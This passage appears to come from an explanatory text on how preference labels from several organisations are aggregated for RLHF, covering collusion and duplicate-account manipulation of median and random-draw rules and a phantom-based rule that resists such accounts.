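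The guarantees also cover only one liar at a time. If fewer than half of the labelers lie, the median on each feature stays between the lowest and highest honest values. But when those honest values differ in sign, the liars can determine the sign of the median. When each labeler cares mainly about a different feature, two of them can also trade votes at the expense of the rest, as stakeholders could when they voted on each state separately.

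Duplicate accounts are a problem even for rules that are strategyproof against any single report. The five organisations with ideal thresholds of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 had a median of 0.4. If the organisation at 0.9 opens two extra accounts and reports 0.9 from each, the median of the seven reports is 0.5. With four extra accounts, it is 0.9. Under an equal draw, the same four accounts raise that organisation's chance of being drawn from 1/5 to 5/9. Pooled RLHF is even easier to exploit, because an organisation that can submit more labels may not need another account. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that pooling already sets the weights implicitly through who takes part.

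A designer can verify identities and fix each labeler's weight before anyone submits a label. For a threshold, the designer can instead use the earlier rule with all the phantoms at the current setting, under which extra accounts don't help. If the honest reports lie on both sides of the current setting, the threshold stays there whatever anyone adds. If they all lie above it, the threshold moves to the lowest report. An extra account can only hold the threshold below that point, which no organisation wants because none has an ideal below the lowest report. The same argument applies in reverse if all the reports lie below the current setting. The drawback is that any one organisation can keep the threshold from moving, so the rule suits a group that is fairly content with its present setting and can't tell who is behind each account.
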